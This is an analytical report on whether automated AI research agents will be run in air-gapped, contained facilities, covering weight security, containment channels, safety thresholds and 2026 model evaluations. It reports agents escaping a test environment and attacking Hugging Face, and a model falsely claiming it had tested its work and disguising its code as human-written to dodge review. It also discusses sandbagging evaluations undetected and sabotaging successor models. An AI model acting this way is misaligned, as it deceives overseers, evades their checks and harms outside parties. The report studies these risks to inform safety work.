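# Whether the first dangerous-capability AI systems to run in isolation will be automated AI researchers

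## AI agents that do AI research, and why isolation is discussed

A research agent is an AI system that carries out AI research tasks over many steps, such as writing code, running experiments and analysing results. OpenAI and Anthropic already use AI agents to help build their next models. Security planners have designed data centres with no working connection to outside networks, for models that are too dangerous, or too attractive to thieves, to run on ordinary infrastructure. Several forecasts place automated AI researchers in these data centres. Whether developers will run them there depends on what research agents need for their work and how much of it an isolated site can supply.

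### From model to agent

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time. It consists mostly of weights, a very long list of learned numbers. A comparatively short program uses them to turn an input, such as a question, into an output. The weights are the expensive part to create, but anyone who copies them and has enough suitable chips can run the model without paying to create it.

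Training produces the weights. A computer gives the model an example, measures how far the output is from the target, slightly adjusts the weights to reduce the error, and repeats the process. In *An Alien Mind* (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, describes the result as the product of repeating one simple improvement step on "a hard-to-imagine amount of compute" (computing power). In the first stage, pretraining, the model learns to predict text. In a later stage, reinforcement learning, it attempts tasks, and the training procedure strengthens whatever led to success. Many of those tasks involve operating a computer, so a model can take actions, and do damage, before its training is over.

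In testing, or evaluation, the developer gives the model problems to find out what it can do, including anything dangerous, without changing its weights. Inference is running a trained model to get output, as happens whenever someone asks a chatbot a question. At the frontier, all of this happens on clusters, which are large numbers of computers with specialised chips, mostly graphics processing units (GPUs), joined by a fast internal network so that they can work on one job together. A chatbot needs the cluster only for inference, while a research agent also needs it for the training runs and tests that it starts.

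On its own, a model only produces output. It becomes an agent when a developer wraps it in software that gives it tools, such as a command line, a file editor and permission to start jobs on the cluster, and feeds the result of each action back in so that the model can choose the next one. This repeats until the task is finished or a person stops it. An agent's capabilities therefore depend on its permissions as much as on its weights, and companies can grant broad permissions internally. Kwon and Casper (2026), in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, define internal deployment as making a system available only within the organisation that developed it. They list things an internal research system may have that customers' chatbots do not: access to the company's private code, the right to change experimental code, the ability to launch training runs, and links to other internal AI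 systems. For research, companies also sometimes use "helpful-only" versions of their models, which comply with any request.

### One research task from start to finish

The research group Epoch AI has broken the work of a frontier laboratory into more than sixty tasks. Its paper *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026) sorts them into six categories: decide, design, build, run, analyse and communicate. OpenAI has since used these categories to classify what its own agents do.

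Suppose a researcher suspects that a model would reason better if its training included more problems with several correct solutions. Someone first has to decide that the idea is worth testing, since the same chips could be used to test a rival idea. That judgement draws on what colleagues have already tried, much of it unpublished. The researcher then designs a comparison between two small models, identical except that only one is trained on the new problems, and chooses a test on which the difference should show.

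The agent then reads the company's training code, finds and changes the part that selects problems, assembles the new data and writes the test. It may need an outside software library, or a paper describing how somebody else handled the same difficulty. When the code works, the agent submits both jobs to the cluster, where they could run for hours or days and a person or an automated system has to monitor them. Epoch AI's list has separate entries for catching problems during a run and for keeping large clusters, where hardware trouble is routine, running reliably and recovering quickly.

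If the new problems seem to help, the agent checks whether the gain could be due to chance or a bug, perhaps repeats the run, and writes up the result. The team then decides whether to drop the idea, try it on a larger model, or include it in the training run for the company's next main model. A larger trial costs far more and may still overturn the small one's result. Pachocki calls even the biggest training runs experiments, whose results sometimes surprise the people who planned them. According to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), a failure at any step can hold up the whole loop.

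By late 2026, agents did much of the work in the middle of this sequence but little at either end. OpenAI reported in September that people still set research priorities, judge which results to pursue, and decide whether to scale up, pause or deploy a system. High-level planning made up a minimal share of what its coding agents wrote. The Decoder's *OpenAI's chief scientist trusts AI with experiments* reports that experiments that used to take Pachocki a week of coding now take AI a weekend, but that Pachocki would not yet let it "take the reins and design the whole thing".

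### Theft, and models that exceed their bounds

People who want to isolate a model may be worried about either of two things, and the remedies overlap less than one might expect.

One worry is that a rival company or a foreign intelligence service could steal the model by copying its weights, and then remove the developer's safeguards. Protection against this kind of theft is called weight security. Cutting the network connection helps because remote attackers can no longer use it to get in or to copy out the weights, which are a very large file.

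The other worry is that the model itself may take steps nobody authorised while pursuing a goal. If it is good at breaking into computers, those steps may affect systems far beyond its own. Containment means protecting the outside world from this. The worry stopped being theoretical in July 2026, when OpenAI discovered that agents had compromised its research infrastructure. It temporarily shut down a service used in training and restored it with much tighter restrictions. Kahn (2026) reports in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* that a group of OpenAI's agents also broke out of a testing environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI responded by pausing reinforcement learning for two weeks on the newest models it meant to deploy, while it strengthened its research environments and extended its monitoring.

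Disconnecting an AI research agent from outside networks addresses much of the risk of theft, but only part of the risk from the agent itself. A developer concerned only about theft can let the agent access every internal machine, but will worry about staff, any of whom might carry the weights out. A developer concerned about the agent also has to worry about those internal machines, because a research agent edits the code that trains other models. It could sabotage its successor, or the tests meant to catch its misbehavior, without communicating with the outside world.

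The risks of an agent escaping and of someone stealing it are also growing together. Pachocki writes that models are becoming superhuman at breaking in and out of computer systems, and expects agents to be able to enter all but the most secure infrastructure. If so, the theft may also be carried out by an agent.

### The older literature on confining an AI

Philosophers and computer scientists were discussing how to confine a dangerous AI well before one existed. *Thinking inside the box* (Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom, 2012) examines an "Oracle AI", a system that acts on the world only by answering questions. The oracle it considers is a superintelligence, an AI well beyond human ability, whose goals might be flawed. The paper reviews various methods of control and concludes that an oracle might be safer than an unrestricted AI but would remain potentially dangerous. One difficulty is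 that answers also affect the world, so a sufficiently clever system might talk its keepers into letting it out.

Babcock, Kramár and Yampolskiy (2017), in *Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence Containment*, brought the subject closer to practical computer security. They discussed barriers to stop artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with roughly human-level ability at most cognitive tasks, from falsifying its tests, gathering resources or hacking computers on the internet. They considered disconnecting the machine insufficient because that would not protect the tests, the monitoring or the hardware from the AI inside. They were also already worried about theft, since they expected a laboratory with a working prototype to attract spies.

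Both works assumed that people would study a confined AI or ask it for advice. An oracle is useful for its answers, which can be short. Babcock and colleagues considered an extreme version that allowed only a few yes-or-no replies. They described containment as a tool for testing and developing safer systems, and agreed with critics that it was not a long-term solution. Nobody in this literature expected a confined AI to do routine work on a company's software.

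Several of their suggestions seem to fit a research agent poorly. They proposed keeping from the AI anything that might help it escape, including works on computer security and manuals for the software and hardware it runs on, and thought many applications could tolerate this. But an agent that improves training software needs those manuals. They also thought only a very small number of people would need to deal with the system directly, so a laboratory could screen and train them carefully. At OpenAI in August 2026, however, the typical researcher was using coding agents every day.

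Babcock and colleagues recognised that inconvenience would matter, and sorted containment by its cost to the user. Light containment is cheap and simple, such as a firewall or a sandbox (a restricted software environment that limits what a program can reach). Medium containment adds costs but keeps them within the same order of magnitude as before, and they thought there was a good chance that responsible researchers would adopt it. Heavy containment is the kind one could trust against a superintelligence, such as a data centre in a very inaccessible place with its output cut to almost nothing. They judged that heavy measures would probably be out of the question in a race between developers, because whoever adopted them would fall behind. They also feared that researchers who ran into a limitation would get around it by breaking something critical to security.

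That is an early form of the argument against isolating research agents. Yet the same authors expected an AGI to need a whole cluster, and pictured one whose machines were connected to each other inside a single data centre but not to the internet. They therefore did not assume that an AGI without outside connections would lack computing power.

### Two dates, and an argument

The question is pressing because OpenAI has set a timetable for automating AI research. Kwon and Casper quote two goals that its chief executive, Sam Altman, set in the autumn of 2025. The company was to have an automated research intern by September 2026 and what Altman called "a true automated AI researcher" by March 2028.

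OpenAI announced on 6 September 2026 that it had reached its goal of building a "research intern", by which it means a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The company said it was making strong progress towards its second goal, an automated AI researcher. In this report, that term means a research agent that would be able to do most of a skilled researcher's work with little direction. According to Kahn, such a system could set its own research questions and run experiments with less human input than a research intern would need.

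OpenAI has also described the 2028 goal in weaker terms. Altman and Pachocki (2026) wrote in *Built for broad benefit* in June that by March 2028 AI systems might do a "significant fraction" of the company's research "in tandem with our own researchers". The difference matters for isolation because a system that works alongside a large staff is hard to isolate from them. If a system instead picked its own questions and rarely needed help, isolation would interfere less with its work, but its developer would have more reason to monitor it. Pachocki says he wants to automate research in a way that keeps people involved, which makes human contact a safeguard as well as an input.

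An AI that does AI research could also be dangerous because it could speed up the development of still more capable AI, a process called recursive self-improvement. OpenAI acknowledges that it does not yet know how to get all the way there safely. Developers' safety policies set capability thresholds, which are levels of dangerous ability that call for stronger safeguards, and an automated researcher is an obvious candidate to cross one. By that reasoning, it should be among the first systems run in isolation.

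The argument against is that isolation would deprive a research agent of the computing power, developer's code, and regular contact with people that it needs, the first in large amounts. On this view, developers will not isolate their research agents, and the first dangerous models to do real work in a sealed facility will be of some other kind, with jobs that require less. The most doubtful step is the claim that isolation removes these things, because "isolation" can mean either a site with no internet link that has its own chips, code and staff inside, or a machine that nobody is allowed to talk to.

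## What counts as a sealed deployment

Whether isolation would deprive a research agent of what it needs depends on which of its links to the world are cut. The relevant links are connections to outside networks, contact with people, and control over resources, meaning the computing power, storage and other programs that the system can claim for itself. A developer can cut each link fully, partly or not at all, and cutting one may leave the others intact.

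### The three channels

When the network channel is fully closed, no data passes automatically in either direction, by cable or by radio. Engineers call this physical separation from every other network an air gap. *Definition of "Air Gapped"* (Josefowitz, 2022), a post on a security mailing list, quotes a definition under which two systems remain air-gapped even if people move data between them by hand. Staff could therefore carry a disk of new papers into an air-gapped data centre every morning and carry results out every night.

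Developers can partly close the network channel in several ways. *Broadcast Zero-Trust Edge Computing* (Srinivasan and Vasu, 2026) describes an AI terminal that runs its model on the device and receives data by broadcast, through hardware with no return path. Such a system can follow the news but cannot send anything back. A one-way link pointing outwards lets results leave but gives a remote attacker no route in. A developer can also give the system a stored copy of the web. No request then leaves the building, but the system can find only what somebody saved, and the copy goes out of date.

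Another partial measure is to limit how much data can leave. The draft *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) puts an air gap around the whole network and uses hardware to limit the data leaving the inner enclosures that hold the weights. Security Level 5 (SL5) is the highest of five levels of protection that RAND, an American research organisation, set out in *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), and is meant to withstand attacks by the most capable states.

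The human channel is fully closed when nobody gives the system instructions, answers its questions or reads what it produces. The usual way to close it partly is to admit only approved staff. Under the SL5 draft, people need the highest of five clearances to enter protected areas without an escort, and two authorised people must be present at all times. The isolated network may still extend over encrypted links to remote offices, for instance in San Francisco, if they meet the same physical requirements. A researcher with the right clearance could therefore talk to agents in an air-gapped network all day from an office in the city. *Roadmap to Secure Data Centers* (Comer and Young, 2026) goes further, with minimal human presence on site, restricted physical inputs and a service that is available only intermittently.

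Whether the resource channel is closed depends on who controls the computing power and has little to do with the amount. A system spread over 100,000 chips is closed on this channel if somebody else has decided what every chip will do, while a system on one rented server is open if it can rent a second. Full closure means a fixed ration that the system cannot enlarge or redirect. The usual compromise is a quota, which closes the channel only partly, because an agent with a quota for experiments can still choose which ones to run. AI Engineer's *sandboxes and execution isolation* recommends written limits on processor use, memory, storage, output and elapsed time, and tests that try to exhaust them. A developer could also require a person to approve any job above a certain size.

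Computer security has an older, stricter rule called total isolation. *AI Safety Landscape for Large Language Models* (2024) defines it as a rule that a confined program may not call any other program. This would stop a research agent at its first step, because an agent acts only by calling other programs.

A sealed deployment is a system doing real work under at least network isolation, which means that no working path connects it to outside networks, though staff and internal machines may still reach it. Strict isolation also rules out contact with people and any resources that the system can allocate for itself. A deployment still counts as sealed if staff carry in screened disks. One with a live one-way link falls just short, and how much that matters depends on the link's direction, since an inbound link could let in an attack and an outbound link could leak the weights.

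### Weight security and containment

Weight security guards against theft of the model, while containment guards against what the model itself might do. *A Model of Pathways to Artificial Superintelligence Catastrophe* (2016) defines containment broadly, to include barriers built into the AI system, which it calls confinement, and measures outside the system, such as enforcement. Its definition does not include preventing theft by people.

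A data centre can have strong weight security and almost no containment. For example, it might have guards, no outside network, a tight limit on outgoing data and a search of everyone who leaves, but give the agents inside administrator rights on every machine. An agent could then easily sabotage its successor, even though a foreign intelligence service would struggle to steal anything from the building.

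The SL5 draft goes part of the way towards this vault. Thiergart and colleagues treat a misaligned model, one pursuing goals its developer did not intend, as a kind of insider who might sabotage research or copy itself out. They expect defences against states to help a good deal with this, but leave measures specific to misaligned AI out of the current version. The draft does, however, require experiments that the models devise to run in confined environments with limited privileges, away from the weights. It also applies different parts of the US government's rules for constructing secure facilities depending on whether the developer fears only the theft of weights and keys, or also sabotage, loss of research secrets and "autonomy threats".

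The opposite arrangement is common in testing. *The Inspect Sandboxing Toolkit* describes software that the UK AI Security Institute built for testing agents. The model runs outside the sandbox, and only the actions it requests, such as running code, take place inside. A tester can make the sandbox very secure while the weights sit on another server with little or no protection. In the extreme case, the developer has published the weights, which *Securing AI from exfiltration* notes is true of most known frontier Chinese models. A tester may then fully isolate one copy while thousands of people run other copies without restrictions.

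Containing a dangerous model for long requires weight security, because a thief can run a stolen copy anywhere. A developer needs containment to secure the weights mainly when the model itself might steal them. A developer worried about spies could therefore reasonably secure the weights first. This form of isolation would be the easiest for a research agent to work in, because it restricts what leaves the building but leaves the agent free to use the cluster.

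### Deployment, training and testing

Training changes a model, testing measures it, and deployment uses it to get something else done. The word "research" blurs these categories for a research agent, as the European Union's AI Act illustrates. Article 2(8) excludes research, testing and development done on a system before anyone puts it into service. Article 2(6) concerns research done by a system, and excludes systems that a developer builds and puts into service solely for scientific research and development. Pistillo (2026), in *Internal deployment in the AI Act*, reads the second exclusion narrowly, so that it would not cover product-oriented work such as using the company's chips more efficiently. On this reading, an agent that improves the company's training process is in service, even if everything it does is research. But it is still unclear whether the Act covers internal deployment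 at all, and exactly which activities before deployment it exempts.

The phases also don't follow each other neatly, because a model can be in use while it is still being trained. Pistillo cites Anthropic's account of provisionally using several versions of Claude Opus 4.6 internally during the later stages of training. OpenAI had GPT-4 available internally for six months before its public release.

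There is a good case for counting every run of a model as a deployment, because the danger comes from running the model, regardless of what the developer calls the run. The OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 had broken out of a testing environment, so a definition that excluded tests would not cover them. It would also give companies a reason to describe risky work as testing.

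But counting every run would make the question about isolation too easy. A laboratory gives up very little by testing a dangerous model in a sandbox, because it only wants the test result. If tests counted, the first isolated system would almost always be whichever model a laboratory was testing, which would not show whether laboratories accept isolation when it slows down work they depend on. The supposed obstacles to isolation, such as the need for computing power, code and colleagues, arise in full only when the system is doing real work.

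Deployment here means that someone uses a model's output for a purpose other than measuring or changing that model. Suppose an agent speeds up a piece of training software during reinforcement learning. This is only training if the developer scores the attempt and discards the code, but it is also a deployment if the developer adds the code to its own systems. Tests and training runs can still provide evidence about the drawbacks of isolation and whether the barriers hold.

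### Six cases

The scores in the table are for a typical example of each system. Permissions vary a lot between companies, so a particular coding agent or sandbox may differ.

| System | Outside networks | Contact with people | Resources it can allocate | Useful work? | Sealed deployment? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public chatbot | Open: users reach it over the internet, and it may search the web | Open to the public | Mostly closed: the company sets limits on each conversation | Yes | No |
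| Laboratory's coding agent | Open or filtered | Open: staff direct it every day | Partly open: it can start jobs within its permissions | Yes | No |
| Test sandbox | Closed, or limited to chosen sites | Partly open: testers set the task and read the record | Mostly closed: testers set the limits | No | No |
| Reinforcement learning on stored web pages | Closed: the pages come from a saved copy | Nearly closed: a program scores most attempts | Mostly closed: each attempt has a fixed allowance | No | No |
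| Model on a classified government computer | Closed to public networks, though other classified machines may connect | Partly open: cleared staff only | Mostly closed: the operator assigns capacity | Yes | Yes, under network isolation |
| System running unattended with no operator | Open, unless someone has cut the connection | Closed while it runs | Depends on its permissions | Yes | Only if someone has cut the connection |

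The classified computer is the clearest case of a sealed deployment, and the reasons for isolating it may have little to do with the model's abilities. *Securing Intelligence* (Viggh and Tsagaratos, 2026), a report from MIT Lincoln Laboratory, recommends air-gapped language models for national defence, research laboratories and critical infrastructure. The report's concerns are confidential information leaking to cloud companies, attacks hidden in the text a model reads, and biases that could sway decisions. These are mostly risks to the organisation using the model. An agency could have the same concerns about a weak model as about a strong one, so finding a sealed deployment does not show that the model inside is dangerous, which has to be judged separately using capability thresholds.

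The fact that a system runs unattended is poor evidence that it is isolated. A program that trades shares overnight may have no contact with its owners until morning, but its purpose is to act on an outside market. Removing the operator prevents a system from affecting the outside world through that person, but it also removes a safeguard.

The test sandbox has the reverse pattern. UK AISI grades isolation by which tools a model may use, how well the sandbox protects the machine it runs on, and network access. It does not grade human contact, which a test sandbox can hardly rule out because a test is useless unless someone learns the result.

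Reinforcement learning on stored pages comes closest to a fully sealed deployment. The model cannot reach the live web, no one watches most attempts, and the allowance is fixed. But each attempt still has an effect outside the environment, because its score changes the weights, which the developer keeps. The developer runs the training to get those changes.

### Research that nobody reads

Suppose a developer puts a research agent in a building with its own chips, a copy of the company's training code and a large library. The agent works for a year and finds a way to train models at half the usual cost. Nobody reads its notes, and the developer then wipes the machines. It is hard to name anyone the agent did this research for.

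The *Frascati Manual 2015*, the OECD's guidelines for measuring research and development, reflects a similar intuition. It requires an activity to be novel, creative, uncertain in outcome and systematic, and to produce results that are transferable or reproducible. The results "cannot remain tacit", meaning they cannot stay solely in the researchers' minds. A business may keep its findings secret as long as it records them for its other researchers. An air-gapped laboratory whose staff read the results can easily meet this last criterion, but the agent in the wiped building fails it.

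The manual is meant for counting research spending, so its definition cannot settle the matter alone. It also assumes a human researcher, which now looks dated. Read literally, it implies that no agent working by itself could do research and development. But the requirement that results be transferable does not depend on that assumption, because knowledge that nobody can ever use adds nothing to anyone's stock of knowledge, whoever or whatever produced it.

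An agent that starts training runs on its own initiative is allocating resources, so it is no longer under strict isolation. This is true even if its discoveries only benefit its successors inside the building, with the agent using the cheaper method to train a better model, which finds a still better method, and so on, without any human reading the results. The developer paying for the building also gains nothing until somebody looks at the latest model or puts it to use.

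A more serious reply is that the developer could wait to read the output. *Good and safe uses of AI Oracles* (2017) proposes a question-answering system that is certain to shut down before anyone reads its answers, and so has no reason to manipulate the reader. A developer might likewise give a research agent a fixed set of jobs and a month to finish them, switch it off, and then open the results. The agent would be strictly isolated for that month and could produce something valuable. But it would still have an output channel, which would open after the agent had stopped. The delay would also make the agent less useful, since nobody could correct a mistaken assumption on the second day or build on an early success.

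The channel's bandwidth is more flexible. A research result can be as small as a yes or no on whether one training method beats another. Thiergart and colleagues suggest several ways to reduce the data that leaves the enclosures holding the weights. One is to remove the model's reasoning and send out only its final response. Another is to send out high-level plans for experiments, which less capable models elsewhere in the isolated network would carry out. Limiting the channel is practical because results are much smaller than weights, so a channel too narrow for quick theft of the weights can still be wide enough for a great deal of research. Over a link limited to one megabit per second, a one-terabyte file of weights would take about three months to send, while a ten-page report would take less than a second.

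A narrow channel can still be dangerous, as it can with an oracle. A research agent often answers with code, which the developer then runs, perhaps to train the next model. Someone has to check that code, and network isolation doesn't help them do it.

If strict isolation includes a ban on ever reading the results, it is therefore incompatible with research by definition. But the same ban would defeat the purpose of every otherwise useful system. A model that analyses satellite images on a classified computer is useless if no analyst may see its findings. So this incompatibility gives no reason to expect that some other kind of system will be sealed before research agents.

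Network isolation creates no such conflict, because the results can go to people and machines inside the boundary. Thiergart and colleagues name a laboratory approaching fully automated AI research as a primary use case for their air-gapped network. If isolation does keep research agents out of sealed facilities, the reason will be practical, because computing power, code or colleagues are too scarce inside or too slow to reach from there.

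## Which capability thresholds matter, and which models have crossed them

A sealed facility is relevant to the question only if the model inside it is dangerous, and outsiders mostly have to take the developer's word on that. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind each publish a safety policy with capability thresholds, including at least one for the ability to do AI research. They define that ability so differently that the same model could cross one company's threshold but not another's.

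### Replacing a researcher, or speeding up research

A developer can define the threshold for automated AI research by how much of a researcher's job a model can do, or by how much faster AI improves once researchers have the model.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* uses both. Its April 2025 version has two levels for what OpenAI calls AI self-improvement. A model reaches the lower level, High, if it helps OpenAI's researchers as much as giving each of them a very good mid-career research engineer as an assistant, compared with how they worked in 2024. The upper level, Critical, means fully automated AI research. A model can reach it by being a superhuman research scientist, or by producing a generation's worth of improvement in a fifth of the time it took in 2024 and sustaining that pace for several months. In May, OpenAI (2026) said the framework was still the foundation of its approach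 to the most serious risks.

An earlier version of Anthropic's policy set the threshold at a model that could do the whole job of an entry-level researcher who works remotely. By April 2026 the threshold was based on the pace of progress instead. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, its published report on the model's tests and safety, gives the threshold as "compressing two years of progress into one". By August, Anthropic had reworded it again, in more detail. In *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), Zvi Mowshowitz, a blogger who reviews these documents at length, called the new wording harder to parse but fine.

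The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework has separate levels for acceleration and automation. A model reaches the acceleration level if its use has already made AI progress substantially faster than in the past. It reaches the automation level if it could do all the work of any Google team that improves AI algorithms, at a similar cost.

The two measures can give different answers for the same model. Suppose an agent can take over a share *p* of the time that a research project needs, and does that part *s* times faster than a person. The whole project then speeds up by a factor of

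1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*).

If researchers spend half their time coding and half waiting for training runs, an agent that codes ten times faster makes the project only about 1.8 times faster. Even an infinitely fast coder would only double the pace. A company could therefore have a model that does much of its researchers' job without compressing two years of progress into one. Conversely, a tool that halves the cost of every training run could greatly speed up progress without replacing any researchers.

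OpenAI's High level is defined by how much a model helps people as an assistant, so a model could reach it and still be of little use without human researchers. A model at OpenAI's Critical level, or at Google's automation level, might be able to work without them.

### Where the newest models stand

Anthropic's June *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5 puts their research ability "well below the capability level of our human engineers" and on the expected trend. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, ran its own tests and got consistent results. Mythos 5 and Fable 5 have the same weights, but Anthropic gives Mythos to a few vetted partners and Fable, with extra safeguards, to everyone. In its September *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, Anthropic again judged that the model had not crossed its research threshold and was not close.

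OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), published on 3 September, rated GPT-6 Astra below High for self-improvement. Eleven weeks later, the *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) rated GPT-6.2 Astra High and its companion model, GPT-6.2 Sol, below High.

| Model | Date of rating | AI research | Cybersecurity | Biology and chemistry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5 | 9 June 2026 | Below threshold | Assessed outside the policy's thresholds | Over the first threshold, below the second |
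| Claude Mythos 5.1 and Fable 5.1 | 1 September 2026 | Below threshold | Assessed outside the policy's thresholds | Over the first threshold, below the second |
| GPT-6 Astra | 3 September 2026 | Below High | Critical | High |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 17 November 2026 | High | Critical | High |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 17 November 2026 | Below High | Critical | High |

OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra to the public rather than isolating it, with what it called its strongest safeguards yet. So at least one model over a research threshold is already in ordinary use over the internet. This is less surprising given that the High threshold describes an assistant, which has to be accessible to the people it helps.

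OpenAI calls GPT-6.2 Astra the first model at this level that it is deploying externally, which leaves open whether its staff were already using another one. Anthropic certainly has a model that it is keeping internal. Its August 2026 risk report covers a "Model 2" for internal use only, which it describes as "somewhat more capable than Mythos 5". Mowshowitz points out an odd contrast between two of the model's results. On a test of how well a model can substitute for Anthropic's researchers, Model 2 scored 62.8%, against 50.3% for Mythos 5 and 54.8% for the older Mythos Preview. On Anthropic's index of general capability, it was only 1.5 points ahead, or about a month of normal progress. Mowshowitz guesses that Anthropic built Model 2 for its own purposes and did not try to give it a range of general skills. If so, general benchmarks will understate the abilities of the models that matter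 most here.

### How companies judge a model that has outgrown the tests

Most of the older tests of research ability are saturated, meaning models score too close to the maximum for the tests to distinguish between them. OpenAI has responded by writing harder ones. It used five for GPT-6 Astra, after dropping one test that was becoming saturated and another that included problems impossible to solve under the test conditions.

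One of the five tests consists of 41 real bugs from OpenAI's own research experiments, which had taken experienced researchers hours to days to fix. Astra fixed 32 of them (78.05%), below the score OpenAI treats as a sign of High capability. Another test gives the agent a single GPU and asks it to train a small language model to a set standard as fast as possible. The score is the share of the baseline time the agent saves, so the best human solution, at 72.38%, is about 3.6 times faster than the baseline. A third test gives the agent five hours and one GPU to improve a small open model on a chosen benchmark.

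OpenAI acknowledges that speeding up a small training run does not show that a model can design and operate a frontier one. The five tests also don't measure whether the model can choose which research ideas should get the company's chips, a decision OpenAI's staff still make themselves.

Anthropic relies more on a general assessment. For Mythos 5 it re-ran one model-training task and also considered examples of staff using the model, internal measures of how much AI was speeding up research, METR's tests, and a list of ways in which the model fell short of human researchers. In one of those cases the model said it had tested its work end to end when it had not. In another it tried to claim that a human had written its code, to avoid a second review. Such cases are decent evidence that Mythos 5 cannot replace an engineer, because an engineer who did these things would not be trusted with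 much. They are weaker evidence about how much it speeds up research, because an assistant can save a company a lot of time even if its work has to be checked.

To judge pace, Anthropic looks at the trend in its capability index, an in-house version of one that Epoch AI publishes. If AI were speeding up AI research, the trend should eventually bend upwards. Mythos Preview scored above the trend in April. Anthropic attributed the extra gain to other causes and concluded that the model had not crossed the threshold, but with less confidence than for any earlier model. Mythos 5 was back on trend. The index is of limited use as a warning because it can register acceleration only after it has happened, and someone still has to work out the cause.

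Anthropic's assessment also relied on a survey of 16 staff members, as METR noted in its review of the company's February 2026 risk report. One changed answer would move the result by about six percentage points, and the respondents work for the company that wants to use the model. They are worth asking because they are among the few people who have watched the model do real research, but the answers of 16 colleagues are weak evidence about whether the company has automated AI research.

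*OpenAI's red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed*, a critical blog post, points out that self-improvement was the only category in the GPT-5.5 system card with no external evaluators. For GPT-6 Astra, the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio tested the model's biology and the security company Irregular tested its hacking, but OpenAI's system card lists only OpenAI's own evaluations for self-improvement. OpenAI also found that Astra, when instructed to evade its monitors, could deliberately do badly on an evaluation without being detected. OpenAI has not reported Astra doing this unprompted on the research tests, but the finding makes a score just below a threshold less reassuring.

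The blog post also criticises the Critical level, mainly because a fivefold speed-up lasting several months would trigger it far too late. At that rate, seven months bring about three years of progress. Anthropic's threshold was a doubling. The post also objects that OpenAI has not defined a generation's worth of improvement, and proposes stopping when a model can complete, half the time, tasks that would take a person two months, as measured by an independent body. OpenAI could answer that the other route to Critical, a superhuman research scientist, might trigger the level earlier, but nobody has said how to recognise one.

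Mowshowitz worries more generally that if a model technically crosses a threshold in a way that seems harmless, the laboratory will change the threshold or find another way to ignore it. Mowshowitz also expects the laboratory to treat a plainly risky model as over the threshold even if the threshold's wording doesn't cover it.

The evidence from both companies so far favors the second prediction. Anthropic shipped Fable 5 with filters that detect attempts to use it for building frontier language models, even though it judged the model well below its own research threshold. OpenAI rated GPT-6.2 Astra as High when it might have found a reason not to, and Mowshowitz (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, gave it credit for "admitting this rather than dodging". The main evidence on the other side is Anthropic's rewording in 2026, though Mowshowitz's objection there was to a narrower definition for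 biological weapons. Mowshowitz accepts that companies must sometimes loosen a rule, because otherwise they would never dare to write a strict one, but thinks the bar for loosening it should be much higher when a decision about a particular model depends on the result.

### Is AI already speeding up AI research?

If the thresholds are about the pace of progress, that pace should show which models have crossed them. The evidence from autumn 2026 is mixed.

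Google DeepMind reported in October that it had seen no significant speed-up in its own AI progress, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026). AI wrote most of its production code, but about 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. The company's internal capability index had risen steadily, and Gemini 4 Argon scored above the trend, which Google attributed to more computing power and organisational investment. Anthropic had offered a similar explanation for Mythos Preview. On this account, Gemini 4 had reached neither of the two levels in Google's 2025 framework.

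In an interview published on 29 November, Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of the laboratory's leaders, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in its recent gains (The News International, *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases*, 2026). This is hard to reconcile with the October report. Kavukcuoglu may have had newer models in mind. Both statements could also be true if improvements are getting harder to find and help from AI is keeping the index on a steady trend, which would hide how much AI contributes.

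On 22 November, OpenAI published the history of its pretraining loss, which measures how badly its base models predict unseen text, in this case the company's own code. METR calculated in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (2026) that the loss had fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than from 2022 to 2025, whereas standard scaling laws would suggest a slowdown.

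OpenAI's sevenfold speed-up can't be compared directly with the fivefold speed-up in its own Critical level, because that level concerns the time between generations of models, and nobody has an agreed way to convert a fall in loss into generations. The figure also doesn't show that AI caused the speed-up, since better data or a new training method devised by people could have had the same effect. It does weaken the case for assuming steady progress by default, and anyone who argues that research agents are still far from these thresholds now has to explain OpenAI's curve.

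### Astra's cybersecurity rating

Meanwhile, a different threshold was changing how OpenAI ran its models. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out Critical capability in cybersecurity for Astra, then still in development. A model reaches that level if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended real systems without human help, or if it can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets given only a general goal. OpenAI confirmed the rating on 1 September in *Path to Astra* (2026), making Astra its first model to receive it.

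The judgement rested partly on tests in which Astra broke into a hardened browser and a hardened operating system while OpenAI's experts supervised but gave it no ideas. Astra also scored 100% on a public benchmark of known flaws, but OpenAI suspects that it had memorized some of them. In Irregular's tests, Astra solved 86 of the 226 hardest-style challenges on real software and hardware, up from 34 for the previous model, but Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target. This rating was therefore also a judgement call, and OpenAI chose the more cautious answer.

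The rating mattered immediately because OpenAI's framework requires safeguards during development for a Critical model, but only before deployment for a High one. OpenAI began moving Astra work into isolated test environments with restricted network and tool access, and paused any work that did not yet meet the new standard. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) explicitly ties the company's strictest controls to the finding that Astra might be Critical in cybersecurity. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) suggests this may be the first public case of a leading laboratory slowing down a model specifically over cyber concerns.

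Part of the tightening had started earlier, after OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July. That was also a response to what agents could break into, rather than to their research ability. Four weeks after the August announcement, OpenAI still rated Astra below High for self-improvement, and more than three months passed before any model it released reached that level.

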